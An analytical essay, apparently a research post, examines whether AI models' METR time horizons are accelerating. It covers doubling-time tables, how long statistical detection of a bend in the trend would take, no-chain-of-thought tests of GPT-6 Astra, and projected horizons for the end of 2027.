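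The time horizons of Anthropic's models doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 and projects ten months ahead, applying different speed-ups to that baseline rate.

| Speed-up since late 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 113 days | 34 h |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 87 days | 60 h |
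| 1.4 (AECI with all developers) | 81 days | 73 h |
| 1.9 (AECI, Anthropic only) | 59 days | about 180 h |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 38 days | about 1,400 h |

The reported time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 40 hours, close to the figure in the first row. The true value could be twice as high, which would fit the speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.4. A speed-up of 1.9 is much harder to reconcile with the reported 40 hours.

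Part of the answer may be that one company sped up more than the industry did. A company that starts a year six months behind the leaders and ends it level with them makes 18 months of progress in 12, even if the leaders keep the same pace. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, and nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's late-2025 break also appears there. But Anthropic already held the horizon record in November 2025, so catching up can't explain why the record didn't grow faster after that.

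AECI scores and METR's time horizons may also no longer track each other. Developers create new benchmarks in response to what models can do, which dprkay suspects may push AECI scores towards straight lines. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. AECI could therefore be rising because of skills that contribute little to long software tasks. But Todd's best guess was that AECI leans towards coding and work by agents, which is close to what METR's horizons measure.

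Unreleased models account for some of the difference, because the public chart shows progress only when companies release their models. A constant delay would not change the chart's growth rate, so the delay must have grown. To make a 1.9-fold speed-up look like the public trend, the delay would have to grow by more than four months over ten months. Anthropic's best unreleased model is 6.9 AECI points ahead of its best public one, or about three months at the recent pace. Even if there had been no delay a year ago, an increase of three months would be too small to hide the whole speed-up.

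Averaging over a long period can hide a recent acceleration. In a straight line fitted to three years of evenly spaced models, the final year gets only about a quarter of the weight in the slope. If horizons doubled every 4.5 months for two years and every 2.3 months in the third, the fitted line would still give a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The doubling time in METR's update therefore doesn't rule out that the growth rate recently doubled. But averaging doesn't explain the figures in the table, which uses only the last ten months.

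Measurement error could explain the table, because the comparison depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.5. METR's interval for that model's horizon runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to more than 12 hours. If the true horizon was 3 hours 20 minutes, horizons doubled every 157 days before that model and every 85 days after it, which is nearly the speed-up METR found on AECI. If it was 8 hours, they doubled every 91 days before and every 131 days after, so growth has slowed.

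## Measurements that would tell the readings apart

### How long the wait is

METR's usual interval of about a factor of two either way means a standard error of about half a doubling per model. On the earlier example paths, growth whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last is ahead of steady growth by 0.4 doublings after 12 months, 1.2 after 18 and 2.7 after 24. If the steady path were known exactly, a single model at 18 months could nearly be enough to tell the two apart, since 1.2 doublings is more than two standard errors.

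In practice, the starting horizon and the first growth rate have to come from the same noisy models, and a straight line can tilt to absorb most of the difference. What remains is the bend. Its size in standard errors is

S = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / σ

where σ is the standard error of one horizon and each e is the distance, in doublings, between the accelerating path and its best-fitting straight line at one model's release date. The table assumes a new record every two months, independent errors, and a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when growth is steady.

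| Months of data | Models | Gap between the paths | S | Chance of detecting the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 0.4 doublings | 0.3 | 9% |
| 18 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 24% |
| 24 | 13 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 78% |
| 30 | 16 | 5.7 | 5.8 | over 99% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the test checks for exactly the right curve. Even with that advantage, a year of data is almost useless for telling the readings apart.

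Measuring more models shortens the wait only slightly. Reaching an 80% chance of detecting acceleration takes about 24 months with a record every two months, between 22 and 23 with one every month, and about 25 with one every four. If the acceleration were half as strong, with each doubling taking 5% less time than the last, detection would take about three years. Cotra's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. If every model's estimate were that uncertain, the wait would lengthen to about 28 months.

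Horizon estimates for different models also share errors, because the same few tasks determine the horizons of all the models near the top of the suite. The average of three models has a standard error of 0.29 doublings if their errors are independent, but 0.41 if half of the variance is common to all three. In the second case, adding more models could not bring it below 0.35. According to METR's Joel Becker, quoted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), adding or removing a single task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, the estimate before METR's March correction, to 8 or 20.

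A shared error in human times would be worst if it affected only the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler tested a systematic error worth 1.2 doublings. If that error affected only tasks longer than a week, it would be as large as the gap between the two paths at 18 months.

The end of a burst is easier to detect. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, the horizon would fall behind the path of continued 3.6-month doubling by 0.13 doublings a month, or 1.6 in a year. With two years of earlier data and a new record every two months, comparing the slopes before and after the slowdown would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting it within a year.

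### What each reading predicts

The horizon trend alone may take two years or more to tell the readings apart, so it makes sense to look for measurements whose results would differ depending on the cause. The table separates the two routes to sustained acceleration: general skills that make long horizons easier to reach, and AI's help with AI research.

| Measurement | Faster steady rate | Temporary burst | General skills | AI research feedback |
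|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time in successive periods, same suite | Constant | Returns to about 7 months | Shrinks once horizons reach weeks | Shrinks as AI adds more to research |
| Growth after RL's share of compute levels off | Stays fast | Slows | Speeds up at long horizons | Speeds up if the feedback is strong |
| Growth at fixed inference compute | Fast | Slow, if longer reasoning drove the burst | Speeds up at long horizons | Speeds up |
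| Growth without written reasoning | Fast, if training improved models generally | Near its old rate, if longer reasoning drove the burst | Little change at horizons of minutes | Speeds up |
| Growth in other domains | Fast where companies can train on the work | Slows as the training gains run out | Speeds up only when that domain's horizons are long | Speeds up in many domains at about the same date |
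| Open-weight models passing a given horizon later | Fast once the developer adopts the new methods | Fast, then slow | Repeat the leaders' earlier doubling times | Depends on the developer's own AI help |
| Pace of progress inside companies | Faster, then level | Falls back | No change needed | Keeps rising |

### The same suite, the same training, the same budget

The first test would require METR to measure old and new models on one suite and fit doubling times to separate periods instead of nested ones. ryan_greenblatt's separate periods ended in August 2025, and the November 2026 suite has so far given only one doubling time.

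Old models are hard to remeasure. METR left many of them out of TH1.1, partly because companies had withdrawn some and others needed large changes to the software that lets them call tools. The main confound is a possible second flat stretch in the scale at longer task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks.

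The test based on RL's share of compute needs figures that companies don't publish. Even with those figures, better pretraining could hide a slowdown in the gains from RL. A cleaner test would compare successive models built on the same pretrained base, such as the three Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and 2025. If the monthly gain from training after pretraining falls once RL's share stops rising, RL gave a one-time boost, whatever happens to the overall trend.

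Researchers could hold inference compute fixed by testing each model at several budgets, plotting its horizon against the budget, and comparing all the models at the same budget. If horizons at a fixed budget doubled every seven months while the headline figure doubled every 3.6 months, greater spending per task would account for about half of the growth. That half might not continue once an agent cost nearly as much as a person's wages. There seems to be no such public series, and METR's chart shows only what models can do with an ample budget. The main difficulty is choosing a unit for the budget, because larger models do more computation for each word they write, and prices change for commercial reasons.

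### Horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can also remove long reasoning with a no-CoT test, which forbids a model from writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought", before it answers. If RL mainly taught models to use long chains of thought, their ability without one should have kept growing at its earlier pace.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test from September 2026. Its suite has 37 benchmarks, including ones on mathematics, puzzles, coding and hidden messages. In 31 benchmarks, the model must give its answer in a single token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. GPT-6 Astra had instructions to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and it used no hidden reasoning on any question.

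The post's rough estimate is a 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. Both estimates are far ahead of an earlier forecast from the same suite, based on models up to April 2026. In that forecast, no-CoT horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

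The estimate depends heavily on how one treats benchmarks that GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, and the ordinary fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. The post therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and an assumed score of zero, which lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks on which results hardly varied gave 9 minutes. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether the model would score zero on two-hour problems, and thought a success rate near 50% on tasks of two to four hours was plausible.

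OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had a no-CoT horizon of 3 minutes, with an interval from under a minute to about an hour. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is three to fifty times as long, depending on the treatment, and the intervals overlap. The raw scores are better evidence of improvement. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% to 77%.

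This counts against the idea that all recent progress comes from longer reasoning. It doesn't favour acceleration over a faster steady rate, because one unusually good model could be a one-time jump in ability. It also isn't a pure test of ability without extra computation. Accuracy rose by a further 12 points when the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each mathematics question, so the model can evidently use meaningless text for extra computation. And the tasks are mostly short questions, which have little to do with managing a software project for a week.

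### Other domains and later developers

METR could cheaply repeat its July 2025 cross-domain study with models from 2026 and 2027 added. The results could show whether horizons on computer-use tasks began to grow faster once they were long, as the general-skills argument implies, or at the same date as horizons on software tasks. Investment would confound this comparison, because a company that starts to train heavily on computer use will produce a speed-up there at whatever date it chooses.

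Repeating the judgement tests from METR's November update in 2027, with the same graders, would give a first growth rate for work with slow feedback. If judgement improved as fast as coding, that would weaken the case that RL on checkable tasks is the main cause. Slow improvement in judgement wouldn't show that the software trend was about to end.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, can help separate the effect of horizon length from that of date. Suppose a leading developer's time horizon grows from 8 to 64 hours while a later developer's grows from 1 to 8. If the doubling from one hour to two takes four months and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the leader needs 7.9 months and the follower 10.8. If both use the same methods and growth is a steady exponential, they need the same time.

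METR has measured several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and it can measure them again on any future task suite. But if a developer's horizon doubles three times and the measurement at each end has an error of half a doubling, the measured growth is uncertain by about a quarter. That is nearly as much as the predicted difference, so the test needs several developers. Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs, which would speed up their growth at a given horizon and hide an effect of general skills.

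### The pace inside companies

Measurements inside companies test research feedback directly. So far they show a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic and no significant acceleration at Google DeepMind.

The pace at which models improve is the best measurement for detecting sustained acceleration. A growing boost to researchers' productivity would not be enough evidence, since even a faster constant pace requires one. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback were too weak to sustain acceleration on its own. A pace that rose to two or three times the old one and stayed there would therefore be another step. A pace well above three times the old one and still rising, without faster growth in computing, would be good evidence for sustained acceleration.

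METR could test whether growth stepped up once or keeps accelerating by repeating its assessment in late 2027 against the same baseline. Anthropic's safety policy also has a useful fixed baseline, which according to Cotra is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. Redactions and one-time jumps in level still complicate such comparisons. For example, dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos implies a noticeably slower current pace than a line that treats the jump as part of the growth trend.

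### Tasks that last weeks

Most of these tests need tasks longer than any that METR has routinely timed. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Three successful attempts at each of a dozen such tasks would cost at least $288,000, not counting failed attempts.

An AI company could easily afford that. Finding the people is harder, since many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month. Time is the more basic obstacle, because a 1,000-hour task takes one person about six months, and at the current rate the record horizon would more than triple in that time. Splitting the work among a team doesn't help much, because METR doesn't count a task as long if people can easily divide it.

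Evaluators therefore need substitutes, and the simplest is to ask experts how long a task would take, as METR already does for most of its longest tasks. If the errors are independent and as large as Barry found in METR's estimates, the average over ten tasks is off by about half a doubling, and the average over forty by about a quarter of a doubling. The main risk is that experts misjudge all month-long projects in the same direction, which is plausible given people's experience with planning software projects.

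MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR built, avoids some of the cost by having the AI write a working copy of an existing program. In April 2026, Epoch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that Epoch believed would take an engineer weeks. METR's horizon for the same model was 12 hours. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because MirrorCode leaves out much of what makes ordinary long projects difficult. The original program determines almost everything the copy should do, and the model can compare its work with the original as it goes, so it rarely has to notice a mistake unaided. A METR researcher said that MirrorCode's tasks were less representative than the existing ones, and that models had partly saturated the suite during its development.

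The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't require long tasks, but it also doesn't measure capability by how long tasks take humans. Using it to detect acceleration means assuming that a ten-point gain represents the same amount of progress at every level, which benchmark scores don't guarantee. The index can also miss large differences in practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on these tasks.

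Company records of real use, such as those Naam relies on, use the same unit and include the messiness of real work, but staff change what they ask for as models improve.

The 80% horizon may be the best stopgap. It is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it was probably still about eight hours for the best models in autumn 2026, and METR can time people on tasks of that length. At the current pace, it lags the 50% horizon by about eight months. But it is more sensitive to broken tasks, because a few impossible ones can change the estimate a lot when the model is supposed to pass four out of five.

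### Results to look for by the end of 2027

The next table projects 15 months ahead from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour time horizon in late September 2026. In the last row, the growth rate rises evenly to twice its current value.

| Path | Doublings by the end of 2027 | Horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate returned in autumn 2026 | 2.1 | about 180 h | 7 months |
| Steady at the current rate | 4.2 | about 700 h | 3.6 months |
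| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 5.1 | about 1,400 h | 2.9 months |
| Growth rate doubles by the end of 2027 | 6.3 | about 3,000 h | 2.4 months |

If the starting and final horizons each have a standard error of half a doubling, a result of 180 hours should multiply the odds of a burst against steady growth by about 60. A result of 1,400 hours should multiply the odds of acceleration against steady growth by only 2.5. If the errors are as large as Claude Opus 4.6's, those factors fall to 3.5 and 1.3. Reasonable dividing lines are about 350 hours between a burst and steady growth, and about 1,000 hours between steady growth and acceleration, provided that METR measures GPT-6 Astra and the new models on the same suite.

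A record below 350 hours would be evidence for a temporary burst, particularly if progress had slowed at several developers and in their unreleased models too. A burst that lasted until the middle of 2027 would be harder to recognise, because it would leave the record at about 410 hours, within the range for steady growth. The main sign would be slower doubling in the second half of the year.

A time horizon between 350 and 1,000 hours would make the faster steady rate more likely, especially if progress from later training stays fast after RL's share of compute has stopped rising. Mild acceleration would still be possible.

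If the record time horizon is above 1,000 hours, the other measurements become important. If horizons for open-weight models and in short-horizon domains are growing more slowly at lengths the leaders passed earlier, general skills are the better explanation. Research feedback becomes more likely if progress inside several companies has risen to more than three times its old pace without faster growth in computing power. A record near 3,000 hours would favour sustained acceleration over steady growth much more strongly than one near 1,400, but only if the newest models also do well on tasks that METR has timed. Otherwise, an error in the estimated lengths of month-long tasks could explain the result.
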